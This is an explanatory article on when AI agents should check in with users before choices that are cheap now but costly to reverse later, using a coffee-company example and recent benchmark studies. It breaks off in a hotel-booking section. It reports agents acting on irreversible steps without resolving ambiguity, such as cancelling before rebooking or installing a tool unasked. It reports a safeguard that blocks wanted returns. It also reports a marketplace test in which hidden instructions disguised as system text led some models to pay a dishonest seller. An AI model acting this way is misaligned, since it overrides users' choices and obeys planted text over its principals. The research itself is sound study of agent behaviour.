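# When AI agents should check in before commitments that are cheap now and costly to reverse later

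## How an agent works through a task and where it can check in

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. People give agents work that takes minutes or hours, much of it in software, and their instructions rarely settle everything. Early on, the agent has to choose things like which tool to use, which supplier to sign up with and which records to work from. Each choice takes only a moment, but later steps build on it, so changing it means redoing or paying for those steps. A choice of this kind is a commitment. The agent can make it alone or check in with the user before going on. An agent that never checks in may work for an hour from a wrong guess, but checking in at every step would save the user very little work.

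### Tool calls and trajectories

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add software called a harness, which gives the model a set of tools. The model writes a tool call, which is a request to do something such as search files, run a command or open an account. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model works from, and the model then uses that result to write its next call. A guide to Claude Code, an agent used mostly for programming, by the AI company Anthropic gives the example of a user who writes "fix the failing tests". The agent chooses the steps itself, and might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read those files, edit them and run the tests again.

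Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that there is no generally agreed definition of an agent, and counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. For commitments, the narrower sense of a system that takes many steps in a row matters more, because a choice can become harder to reverse only if other steps follow it.

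An agent's trajectory, also called a transcript or trace, is the full sequence of its actions and observations on one task. The trajectory is different from the outcome. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, a trajectory ends with the agent telling a customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation. Trajectories vary greatly in length, and the tasks in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) took from 1 to 121 actions. The paper describes an agent that spends 30 actions building the wrong table for a quarterly report because it assumed calendar quarters when the user meant fiscal quarters. A question at the second step would have prevented this.

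Tool calls that fetch a price list or open a file only read information, while those that open an account, delete a folder or send customer records to an outside firm change something.

### What requests leave out

An underspecified task is one whose instructions lack information the agent needs to do it as the user wants. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming agents, describes real requests as "frequently underspecified". Users leave out some details that are so familiar they seem too obvious to mention. They leave out others because they have not yet decided, or do not know that there is a choice.

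A request also rests on unstated assumptions, which linguists call presuppositions. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that exactly one reservation fits the name. A listener normally supplies a missing presupposition and carries on, in the philosopher David Lewis's words, "provided that nobody objects". *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this account to agents and argues that a tool result can serve as the objection, as when a search shows two reservations for Silva.

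Suppose the owner of a small coffee subscription company asks an agent to "set up customer analytics", meaning roughly a way to see who buys what and who comes back. Before the agent can build anything, it must choose three things she didn't specify: a database host (a firm that runs the database on its own machines for a monthly fee), a data source (such as the web shop's orders, the payment company's records or the mailing list), and a paid service that turns the data into charts.

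Gulati and colleagues sort missing information into four kinds, taken from an earlier benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) named LHAW, and the coffee company example has all four. The goal is unclear because the owner may care about customers who cancel or about which advertisements bring in new ones. The input is unclear because the agent could use any of three sets of records. There may be a constraint the owner did not mention, such as a spending limit or a promise to customers that their data will stay in the country. The agent also lacks context, such as whether the company counts the cafés that buy wholesale as "customers". Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, add another problem, contradictory instructions, which make up 22% of the gaps they planted in 300 programming and database tasks. The coffee company would have this problem if a note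 in its shared files forbade new subscriptions.

LHAW distinguishes gaps that make the task fail, gaps that lead to a valid result the user did not intend, and benign gaps, where the agent succeeds anyway. For example, if two database hosts have the same price and features, the owner may not care which one she gets.

A careful user could close many gaps in a request in advance. OpenAI's *Best practices*, a guide to the company's programming agent Codex, recommends including the goal, the context, the constraints, and what should be true when the task is complete. But no user foresees everything, and developers don't expect them to. OpenAI expects an agent to fill in details on its own "while carefully controlling real-world side effects", according to its account of the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. That leaves the question of which gaps the agent may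 fill without asking.

### Four steps open to the agent before a choice

Zhao and colleagues propose a standard for when an agent may act. For every claim the action relies on, one of three conditions must be met before the user loses the chance to object: the agent's observations show that the claim is true, the user has settled it when asked, or the agent has told the user about it while the action can still be undone.

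To state the first condition exactly, let σ be the set of all world states that could have produced the agent's observations, and φ the set of states in which the claim is true. The observations settle the claim if σ ⊆ φ, meaning the claim is true in every state still possible. They refute it if σ and φ have no state in common. Otherwise the claim is open, and the agent has to look further, ask or disclose. The second condition covers two different check-ins, because a user can settle a claim by answering an open question or by authorising the action as it stands, so there are four steps in all.

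A **look-up** is a read-only step in which the agent finds something out for itself. At the coffee company, the agent can look things up without taking any of the owner's time. It can list the subscriptions the firm already pays for, which may include a database host, and check whether the web shop's order table contains customer names.

However, an agent that looks something up learns only what the tool returns. Zhao and colleagues asked 36 agents to take an irreversible action on a record, such as a reservation, and varied what the search showed when two records matched the description. When the search listed both, the agents went ahead in 20% of runs. When it showed one but gave the total as two, they went ahead in 54%. When it returned the first match with no sign of another, they went ahead in 79%, almost as often as when only one record existed. Three newer models from Anthropic and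 OpenAI never went ahead in the first two conditions, but did so in 93% to 100% of runs when the search gave no sign of a second match.

Better reasoning would not have helped there. If everything the agent can read is the same whether there is one matching record or two, then any agent, however careful, is equally likely to act before asking its first question in either case. So if the coffee company has two web shops and the agent's search returns only the first, the agent will miss the second unless it asks. The agent also can't look up information that isn't recorded anywhere, such as how much the owner is willing to spend.

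A **clarifying question** asks the user for information missing from the request. The agent might ask the owner whether she mainly wants to know who cancels or which advertisements work, since the answer determines which records it needs. This leaves the choice to her, but answering takes her attention, and the work may stop until she replies. A question is therefore worth asking only if the answer could change what the agent does next.

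**The agent can ask the user to confirm a stated plan** that it has chosen but not yet acted on. It might propose to use the database host the company already pays for, import the orders from the web shop and subscribe to a charting service at 40 dollars a month. The owner can approve, amend or refuse. Approving a plan takes less effort than answering an open question, but it leaves her responsible for spotting mistakes. If the agent leaves the wholesale cafés out of the plan without saying so, she has to notice that they are missing.

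**Act and give notice.** The agent goes ahead and tells the user while the act can still be undone. For example, it might start a 14-day free trial of the charting service and write to the owner the same day, saying when the trial becomes a paid subscription and how to cancel. The notice has to reach her before the trial ends. This approach doesn't suit acts that can't be undone, such as uploading customers' addresses to an outside firm. Even when a choice can be undone until a deadline, the money, time and rework needed to undo it can rise long before then.

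In this step, agents seem better at going ahead with a reversible action than at telling the user about their doubt. Zhao and colleagues made the action reversible for 13 of their agents and gave them a tool to restore the record. Agents that had held back then acted more often. But 12 agents acted in some runs after a search had counted a second record, and 11 of them told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs.

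An agent can also combine these steps, and looking something up first usually improves the steps that follow. An agent that has read the list of subscriptions can ask the owner whether there is any reason not to use the database she already pays for, instead of asking which database she would like, which she may be unable to answer.

### What current products provide

The main programming agents have most of these steps built in. In Claude Code, the agent can call the AskUserQuestion tool, which pauses the work and shows the user multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's developer documentation gives choosing a database for a new project as a typical example. Each call holds one to four questions, with two to four options each. Subagents, which handle parts of the task for the main agent, cannot use the tool, so they cannot ask the user this way before making a commitment.

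Plan mode corresponds to confirmation. Claude Code reads files and explores, asks any questions it needs to, and writes a plan. In most set-ups, it cannot edit the project until the user approves the plan. Codex also has a plan mode, and OpenAI suggests that users with only a rough idea ask Codex to interview them before it writes any code. In January, GitHub (2026) announced a plan mode and a question tool for its command-line agent, Copilot CLI.

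A third device is the permission prompt, which applies to a single action. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex in its standard setting edits files and runs commands freely inside the working folder, but asks before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. Such a prompt checks whether an action is allowed, but not whether it is what the user had in mind. For example, a user who permits the agent to contact a database host may not have compared that host with others.

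Users also treat the two kinds of approval differently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt contained a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of them refused it. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less watchful.

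Partly on this evidence, Anthropic made "auto mode" the starting mode of Claude Code in August 2026. In this mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond the request. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions", unless the user's instructions rely on them. The change is mixed for commitments that are hard to reverse, because signing up with the wrong database host destroys nothing, and a reviewer looking for dangerous actions may well let it through.

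Acting first and then notifying the user has the least support. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic notes that these copies do not cover databases, outside services or software already released to customers. Two of the coffee company's three choices fall into these categories.

In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Anthropic found that Claude Code most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped to clarify a vague request in 13% of cases and to seek approval before an action in 11%. The figures predate the switch to auto mode, and Claude itself classified the reasons. They also don't measure whether the stops came at the right moments.

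### How experiments stand in for users

Experiments on that point need thousands of runs, so researchers usually replace the person with a simulated user, a second language model that answers the agent's questions. In the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues, for example, the simulated user gives a stored answer if the question is about one of the gaps deliberately left in the task. Otherwise, it replies only that the question is irrelevant.

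Many of these experiments report pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts at a task succeeds. If an agent succeeds in half of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%, whereas a user who runs the agent once has only a 50% chance of success.

Agents already have the means to check in. The remaining questions are when a check-in is worth the interruption, whether agents ask at the right times, and whether they can learn to when they don't.

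## What makes a choice costly to reverse

Whether a check-in is worth the interruption depends partly on what it would cost to change the choice later. This reversal cost has two parts. The first is exit fees, such as cancellation charges, lost deposits and the rest of a contract the user can't leave. The second is rework, which covers everything the agent or the user has to redo because it depended on the old choice. If t is the step the agent has reached, then

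R(t) = E(t) + Σ wᵢ, summed over every step i in D(t)

where E(t) is the exit fee at that moment, D(t) is the set of steps so far that depend on the choice, and wᵢ is the cost of redoing or adapting step i. D(t) includes the choice itself, since the agent has to make it again.

Suppose the agent at the coffee company opens an account with a database host at step 3 and then works on to step 60. With invented but plausible numbers, the cost of changing hosts grows like this:

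| Agent has reached | What depends on the host | Cost of changing host |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | The account | 1 action |
| Step 14 | Also 5 steps that set up tables and 6 that import the orders | 12 actions |
| Step 60 | Also 18 steps that write queries and 6 that connect the charting service | 36 actions, plus a month's fee of 50 dollars |

By step 60, switching hosts requires a migration instead of a fresh import, because the owner has corrected some customer records in the new database and the agent must carry over those corrections, which exist nowhere else. The other 22 steps, such as tidying product names in the web shop, don't depend on the host, so they add no work to a switch. A week's pause adds no rework either, though it may take the account past a billing date.

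The agent can also keep wᵢ low by writing queries in standard SQL, the common language of databases. These mostly run on another host with few changes, while queries that use one host's special features need rewriting. An agent may rewrite 18 queries in minutes, so a count of actions can overstate the work for the owner, though she would still have to check that the new figures match the old ones.

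*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that the damage from a wrong early action includes all the later steps it sets in motion. The paper is discussing irreversible actions, but the same thing happens with the database host, which the agent could have dropped with one action at step 3.

### Destructive, high-stakes and uncertain choices

A deletion is as hard to reverse immediately afterwards as it will ever be. If an agent permanently deletes the only copy of last year's orders, nothing it does later makes them harder to recover. A permission prompt just before the deletion can prevent this kind of mistake. The same prompt is much less useful when the agent opens a database account, because there is almost nothing to lose yet.

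The stakes of a choice are the harm it does if it is wrong, which is separate from how costly it is to reverse. Turning off the web shop's checkout on a busy Saturday could lose the company thousands of dollars in an hour, but one click turns it back on. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating how agents act under risk, has separate scales for severity of harm, permanence, and how far other components depend on the affected one. Permanently deleting cache files (temporary copies that software can usually recreate) scores high on permanence even if the files contain nothing sensitive.

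How unsure an agent is about a choice is separate from how hard the choice is to reverse. An agent may be unsure whether to call a report "Sales" or "Orders", but the owner can rename it in seconds. It may also be confident about a database host that turns out to store data abroad, which is much harder to fix. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding how an agent should handle each tool call, separately estimates the probability that an action is wrong (p) and the consequence if it is (c), then multiplies them to get the expected loss, r = p × c. For a commitment, c depends on when someone discovers the mistake.

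### Four hard cases

A 14-day free trial that renews automatically costs nothing to leave before it ends, but leaving after that costs the price of a month or a year. The agent can avoid that charge by cancelling or giving notice in time. But if it starts building the owner's charts in the service on day 2, the work needed to rebuild them elsewhere begins to grow while leaving is still free. By day 13, cancelling would mean throwing away the charts.

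Cancelling a non-refundable booking forfeits the full price from the first minute, so on its own the booking is like a deletion, which doesn't get harder to reverse with time. It becomes a commitment once other arrangements depend on it. If an agent books a flight, then books a hotel and tells three colleagues to meet on that date, changing the flight means losing the fare and also rearranging the hotel and the meeting.

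Changing a data format usually involves no exit fee, only rework. Suppose the agent stores the date of each order but not the time. Adding the time later means changing the tables, the import and every query that groups orders by date. If the web shop has deleted its old records by then, the missing times can't be recovered.

The definition is hardest to apply when an agent cancels a flight before finding a new one. No later step depends on the cancellation, and the airline may charge no fee. But getting the seat back can quickly become expensive even if the agent does nothing more, because other passengers book the remaining seats and the fare goes up. E(t) therefore has to include the price of regaining whatever the user gave up, as well as what a supplier charges for cancelling. An agent can avoid the problem by securing the new seat first, but the benchmark AgentAbstain documents agents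 that cancel before rebooking.

### Reversibility classes and the reversibility ratio

In April 2026, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, examined what it costs when a user changes the instructions while an agent is working. They sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world outside the agent's own context:

- Idempotent (I): the action changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo. Reading a file is an example.
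- Reversible (R): an exact inverse exists, and carrying out the action and then its inverse leaves the world as it was. An agent can create a file and then delete it.
- Compensable (K): there is no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state. An agent can send a correction after an email, or cancel a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible (X): no compensation exists, or it costs too much. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

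The reversibility ratio of a task T is the share of its available tools that fall into the first two classes:

ρ(T) = (number of tools in I or R) / (number of all tools available for T)

If the coffee company's agent has eight tools and five of them are idempotent or reversible, ρ is 5/8, or 0.625. Anyone who knows the tools can calculate this before the agent starts, which helps when deciding which tools to allow. But the ratio doesn't reflect how often the agent calls each tool. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of n actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions with an unavoidable cost of undoing. That holds only if the agent uses the tools that are neither idempotent nor reversible at least as often as their share of the toolbox. If an agent with a ratio of 0.625 reads 50 files and sends one email, it has taken one such action, but the formula gives at least 19.

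They also define an adaptation cost, which is closer to reversal cost and combines the cost of the compensating actions with the work the agent has to discard. Their method, the Revision Absorber, finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, goes back to just before it, compensates for what followed and continues from there. In simulated event planning, travel and publishing tasks, it discarded an average of 0.78 actions per run, compared with 11.41 for an agent that started again. Quality was about the same, at 3.07 and 3.17 on a five-point scale.

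In these runs, the new instructions arrived right after the agent's first compensable action, before much depended on it. The researchers also varied the timing, using a scripted stand-in for the model. With the stand-in, starting again wasted 5.33 actions if the change came right after the first compensable or irreversible action, and 7.67 if it came after the last.

### How POLAR scores an action

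Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, published in October, turn reversibility into a score that a program can check before each tool call. A person first writes down, for every tool that changes something, how its effects can be undone. Each entry belongs to one of five tiers:

| Tier | What the entry records | Score φ |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly undoes the action | w |
| T2 | The action can be undone while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
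| T3 | Another tool makes up for the action at a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| T5 | The action has an effect outside the system, such as an email | 0 |

The weight w, at most 1, is the writer's confidence in the entry. A T3 action with a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 scores 0.855. Rebooking a cancelled flight is compensation rather than an exact undo, because the new booking gets a new reservation number.

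Before the agent acts, POLAR works backwards through the proposed actions, starting with the last, and looks for a way to undo each one. The score of the resulting undo plan π is that of its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(u), over every undo step u in π

POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete plan or if the score is below 0.80.

Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service with six models in three domains. Mean task reward, on a 0-to-1 scale, rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks, but most did worse on retail tasks, where POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may well have wanted. In a separate airline test with one model, a version that blocked nearly every change gained about as much as the full system (0.087 against 0.080). The benefit may come from refusing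 more often rather than from judging reversibility well.

### When every step is reversible

Neither scheme is likely to flag the coffee company's database host. The agent can close a free account, drop a table and delete a saved query, so every step is reversible and would score close to 1. POLAR scores an undo plan by its weakest step, so a plan with sixty steps at 0.99 scores 0.99, the same as a plan with one such step. POLAR adds up the losses along each plan only to choose between plans that have already passed.

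These labels measure how easily the agent can return to an earlier state. It could return to step 2 with a few commands that delete everything it had built, leaving an empty database. But the owner wants the same analytics on a different host, so the agent has to redo the work.

Zhai and colleagues count this discarded work in their adaptation cost, but their classes leave it out. They write that an agent that has taken only idempotent and reversible actions can absorb any change "at near-zero cost". The Revision Absorber checks for conflicts only among compensable and irreversible actions, so it would not flag the database host. When the test included only idempotent and reversible tools, the Absorber scored 3.70 for quality, the same as an agent that carried on under the new instructions. An agent that started again scored 3.93 and discarded four actions.

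Other labels for single actions have the same limit. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) rates each tool from 1 to 5 based on its name and description. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) also uses the arguments of the call, so the same tool can get a low rating for a narrow request and a high one for a bulk request. This is more precise, but nothing in the call that opens a database account shows that 35 later steps will depend on it. The dependency scale in *AURA-Eval* is closer to what is needed, but at step 3 nothing depends on the account yet. *CASEL* can keep a running total of risk, which helps with many small risks. It would flag the choice of database host only if each later step also raised the risk recorded for step 3.

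Checks on single actions also miss things the agent fails to do. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined programming runs whose code worked. With GLM-5.3, 57% of these runs left out a required safety step, while 30% contained a forbidden action. Omission is a different problem from accumulation, but detecting either requires checking the whole trajectory.

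An agent would catch this kind of commitment only if the label were attached to the choice and updated as the work goes on. The agent could keep a list of its open choices, record which of them each new step depends on, and check in before any block of work that would make one of them much harder to reverse. At the coffee company, that point comes just before step 4. The agent's plan already contains most of the later steps, so it could roughly forecast when such points will come. It would first have to notice that it had made a choice, which is harder when it picked the host out of habit.

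### Switching costs and lock-in

Economists call the cost of moving from one seller to another a switching cost. Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer's survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007) explains why switching costs often come with low opening prices. If moving to a rival costs a buyer s, the current seller can charge up to s more than the rival before the buyer would save money by leaving. Sellers therefore compete for new customers with low prices and recover the money later, a pattern Farrell and Klemperer call "bargains-then-ripoffs".

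Suppose leaving the database host at step 60 would cost the coffee company 300 dollars in fees and staff time. The host could then charge the owner up to 300 dollars more than a rival would over the time she stays, and it can use a free trial to win such customers. In the simplest version of the model, the early discount and the later premium cancel out, so she pays no more overall. She can still lose if her needs change and the host no longer suits her. An agent that compares only opening prices will misjudge the total cost of each host.

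W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) describes how a series of sensible choices can lead to a poor result. In one example, technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, and technology B gives its first adopter 4. Both improve with use, but B improves faster. Each technology's payoff would reach 13 after 30 adoptions, and after 100, A's would be 20 and B's 34. The first person chooses A, which makes A slightly better for the next person, while B stays at 4. Everyone therefore chooses A, although B would eventually have been much better.

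Arthur wrote about markets with many separate adopters. A single agent could look ahead, but if it only ever picks the next step that takes the least work, it behaves like those adopters. Writing one more query for the current host always takes less work than moving, at step 30 and again at step 31.

### Does delay raise the cost?

The best-known evidence that late changes cost more comes from software. In *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), Barry Boehm plotted the relative cost of fixing an error against the project phase in which developers fixed it. The cost rose about 100-fold before delivery for large projects, but much less for small ones.

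In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced this belief to its sources and then tested it. Nearly every citation they found led back to Boehm's book or related work. Boehm's curve was based on data from large 1970s systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, and the original data points are not available to check.

For their own test they used 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers had logged their working time and the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. The median requirements error took 13 minutes to fix in a requirements review, 10 in tests of single components, 33 in integration tests and 24 in tests of the whole system. Even at the 90th percentile, the time only tripled, from 42 minutes to 126. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The one exception was planning errors, which took 8 minutes to fix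 in a requirements review and 24 in component tests.

The study has limits. The typical project had six people and lasted two months, and all the teams used a method that heavily emphasizes early review. The logs stop before delivery. The researchers also averaged the time spent on each review or test over the defects it found, which can hide a few defects that took very long to deal with among many that were quick.

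Still, the results count against the idea that an error gets much harder to fix just because time passes. A misspelt label takes as long to correct in June as in January, because nothing depends on it. In the formula, D(t) stays small for most defects, and about a quarter of the defects in the logs were documentation problems.

We can learn much less about design choices from defects. In the logs, a defect is something that must change to make the product correct. A database host that costs too much can still return correct figures, so it wouldn't count. The logs also cover only problems that somebody fixed. If a team works around a database because it is too expensive to replace, the data won't include the cost of replacing it. Menzies and colleagues accept that early decisions about a system's basic architecture may still be too expensive to change.

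Research on technical debt, the extra work that early shortcuts create later, deals with such decisions more directly. Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi (2026), in *The Dangers of Non-Self-Fixed Architecture Technical Debt*, include technology choices among the sources of architectural debt. They note that this debt spreads through dependencies and often takes more work to fix than problems confined to one piece of code. It is less clear how fast that work grows. *Measuring the Impact of Technical Debt on Development Effort in Software Projects* (2025), a study plan, still treats it as an open question whether delaying the removal of debt makes later features take more work.

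Some evidence about agents comes from *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), in which programming agents built software in stages on top of their own earlier code, without knowing what later stages would require. In one problem, the first stage is to build a tool that searches Python files. An agent that writes Python-specific rules throughout the program has to rewrite much of it when the second stage adds two more languages, and again when the fifth adds three. Across all 36 problems, the average cost per stage rose 2.2-fold from the first stage to the last. The programs also grew and the requirements changed, so early choices may explain only part of the rise. Gulati and colleagues have measured more directly what agents lose when clarification comes late.

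Even a choice that is very hard to reverse causes a problem only if someone wants to reverse it. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management (TDM Guide for Practitioners)* (2026) likewise treats technical debt as a problem only where people plan to change the system. If the owner of the coffee company would have picked the same database host herself, she will never need the 36 actions.

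## How agents choose tools, vendors and purchases when the user has not specified them

An agent's defaults, the choices it makes when the user hasn't specified any, affect how often it picks what the user would have picked. Researchers have measured these defaults in programming, simulated markets and hotel booking. Only the programming agents could ask a question first, so the other experiments show how agents fill gaps in a request but can't show that an agent asked too little.

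### What Claude Code picks

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code open-ended requests that named no product, such as "i need a database, what should i use" and "add user authentication". They tested three models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) on four newly started software projects, using 20 categories of tool and five wordings per category. Some categories didn't apply to every project, which left 270 pairings of prompt and project. Each model ran each pairing three times, for 2,430 responses in all. They reset the project between prompts.

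A separate Claude Code process read each response and noted the main tool. It found a clear pick in 2,073 responses, and a manual check of 50 put its accuracy at about 85%. In July 2026 a follow-up from the same research company, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, reported on the same prompts with two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. These are the most common picks in seven categories, as shares of the responses with a clear pick:

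| What the project needed | Three models, February | Fable 5, July |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic testing and release | GitHub Actions, 94% | GitHub Actions, 100% |
| Payments | Stripe, 91% | Stripe, 100% |
| A place to run the finished app | Vercel, 77% | Vercel, 50% |
| Database | PostgreSQL, 58% | PostgreSQL, 53% |
| User sign-in | Custom code, 48% | Custom code, 64% |
| Switches that turn features on and off | Custom code, 69% | Custom code, 71% |
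| Caching (keeping results ready for reuse) | Redis, 42% | Custom code, 57% |

The agent takes the project into account. In the February study, it recommended Vercel for every web project written in JavaScript, but mostly Railway for the one written in Python. Within a project, its choices were fairly stable. When the same model got the same prompt three times, it picked the same tool every time in 73% of cases and three different tools in only 2.5%. Rewording a request changed the top pick about a quarter of the time.

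The default can also change when the user switches to a newer model. For one of the JavaScript projects, Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma, a library that connects programs to databases, in 79% of its picks. Given the same project, Opus 4.6 always chose a newer rival, Drizzle. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that their data can't separate a tool's quality from how often it appears in a model's training text.

### Building instead of buying

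Custom code made up 12% of all picks in the February study, and between 11% and 13.7% for each of the three models. The share rose to 20.5% for Opus 4.8 and 21.4% for Fable 5. Amplifying attributes the rise to the model generation, since the two newer models have training data up to the same month. That is plausible, but it is hard to rule out other changes in training with two models from one company. The rise also varied by category. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Fable 5 did so in 57% of its caching picks. For feature switches, the share rose only from 66% to 71%.

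When asked to "add caching" to the Python project, Sonnet 4.5 proposed Redis, a separate program that stores data in memory. Fable 5 wrote a small cache of its own and noted that the user could switch to Redis once the app ran as several processes. All 16 of Fable 5's home-made caches came with a similar note, and in 53 of its 163 custom builds it named a particular product to move to later. These choices should be easy to reverse, because the user has no contract to leave and only a small piece of code to replace. However, Amplifying did not try any of the swaps, so the evidence that they are easy comes from the agent's own notes.

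In one run, Fable 5 wrote its own sign-in code instead of using Supabase, a hosted service that includes user sign-in. It explained afterwards that "Supabase needs an account and API keys only you can create". Needing an account was a natural point to check in, since the user could have created one or said that she would rather not. A home-made sign-in system is easy to replace on the first day but much harder to replace once customers have registered with it.

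For databases, Fable 5 often left the host, the harder choice to reverse, undecided. PostgreSQL is free software that many firms will host, so choosing it doesn't tie the user to any of them, and Fable 5 named no host in 40% of its database answers. If the coffee company's agent did the same, it could write its tables and queries first and leave the choice of host until the owner was ready to put the system online. In 13% of the answers, however, Fable 5 chose Supabase as a complete package, which settles the database, the host and often the sign-in system at once.

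### Vendors with an interest in the default

Amplifying sells benchmarking and testing to developer-tool companies that want programming agents to find and use their products. It gains if those companies believe that agents decide which tools succeed, and its July study calls a home-made tool "a deferred sale". Anyone can check the counts in the February study, because its prompts, responses and extracted picks are public, but the advice to vendors deserves more caution.

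An agent's developer can also have a financial interest in which product the agent picks. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) compared 735 responses from each agent to the same prompts in 12 categories. The agents' most common picks matched in seven categories, and in six of those the pick was custom code. Claude Code recommended Bun, Anthropic's program for running JavaScript, in 63% of relevant responses, against 13% for Codex. Codex recommended Statsig, OpenAI's service for turning software features on and off, in 27%, while Claude Code never made it the main pick.

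Ong chose those two categories because of the acquisitions, and the Bun figures come from only 30 responses per agent. He also warns that the gaps don't prove deliberate steering, since training data or the amount of documentation could produce them. The cause matters less to the user than the result, so an agent that picks its own developer's product could say so in one sentence when it proposes the choice.

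Later studies by Amplifying found that OpenAI's app-building agent Dots defaults to OpenAI's own platform, and that asking for a tool in Chinese instead of English can change which one a model chooses. Few users would expect the language of a request to affect which supplier they get.

### Whether Claude Code could have asked

Claude Code was free to ask questions in these experiments. It asked a clarifying question in 136 of the 357 February responses without a clear pick, and asked for permission in another 68. Together, these make up about 8% of all responses. Before choosing a tool to run background jobs, for example, it once asked how many jobs the user expected and whether they had to survive a restart.

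The true share is probably higher, because the count excludes responses that both named a tool and asked something. For example, the Sonnet 4.5 response that proposed Redis began by asking for permission to edit the files.

In any case, a low share would not show that agents ask too rarely, because many of the prompts asked for advice, and someone who asks what to use can still reject the answer. The user loses that chance when the agent immediately acts on its own advice. In one of the published examples, a user asks which database to use, and the agent recommends PostgreSQL with Drizzle and installs Drizzle in the same response.

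The projects also had no real owner with a budget, a deadline or a dislike of monthly fees, so nobody can say which picks were wrong or how an owner's answers would have changed them. To detect when an agent asks too little, an experiment needs user preferences that the agent can't see but could learn by asking.

### Taking the first offer

Many programming tools are free to start using, but *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies paid purchases. In its simulated market, some agents buy for customers and others sell for businesses. Up to 300 invented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors, serve 100 customers. A buying agent searches for businesses, messages them, receives proposals and pays for one.

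The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer:

U = V × F − P

Here V is what a suitable purchase is worth to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items requested. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price paid. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas at a restaurant with live music, and flautas cost 11 dollars on average, so V is 22 dollars. A restaurant that has flautas for 10 dollars and live music gives a value of 12. One with flautas at the same price but no music gives −10, because she has paid for something she can't use.

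Agents favoured whichever business sent its proposal first, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market. They almost never chose the third proposal. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, though it was 4.5 times in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some conditions.

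The order of search results had much less effect. When three identical businesses appeared in a list, the stronger models chose each about equally often. Agents see a list all at once but receive proposals one by one, so their trouble seems to be deciding when to stop looking.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that speed beats quality in such a market. Their selection rates show how much a business gains by answering first, but not how much better the later proposals were, and so not what the customer lost. There is some indirect evidence of a loss. When the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, the total value to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65% with Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that more contacts brought in more unsuitable early proposals, which the agents accepted.

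Some sellers' descriptions also contained false claims or hidden instructions. These had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5, but text disguised as a system instruction often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the dishonest seller.

The experiment did not test whether agents ask their customers too little, because no action in this market let an agent contact its customer. There was also little to ask, because the customer had already stated the items and features she wanted. The agents skipped a look-up, which here meant waiting for the other proposals and comparing them. A check-in alone would not have fixed that, because a customer who is asked to approve the first proposal still sees only one price. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may wait for more proposals before choosing.

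### Price against quality

When a user has not said how to weigh price against quality, the agent has to decide that too. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) measured how 28 language models make this trade-off, using 3,600 booking tasks built from 179 real hotels in New York. Half the tasks offered two hotels and half offered three. Each hotel was listed with its price, star rating, review score and other details, including whether cancellation was free. Each model received every task twice, with the options in a different order.

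For the two-hotel tasks, Kireyev fitted a standard model of choice:

Pr(A) = σ(c + f(p_A) − f(p_B) + (x_A − x_B) · γ)

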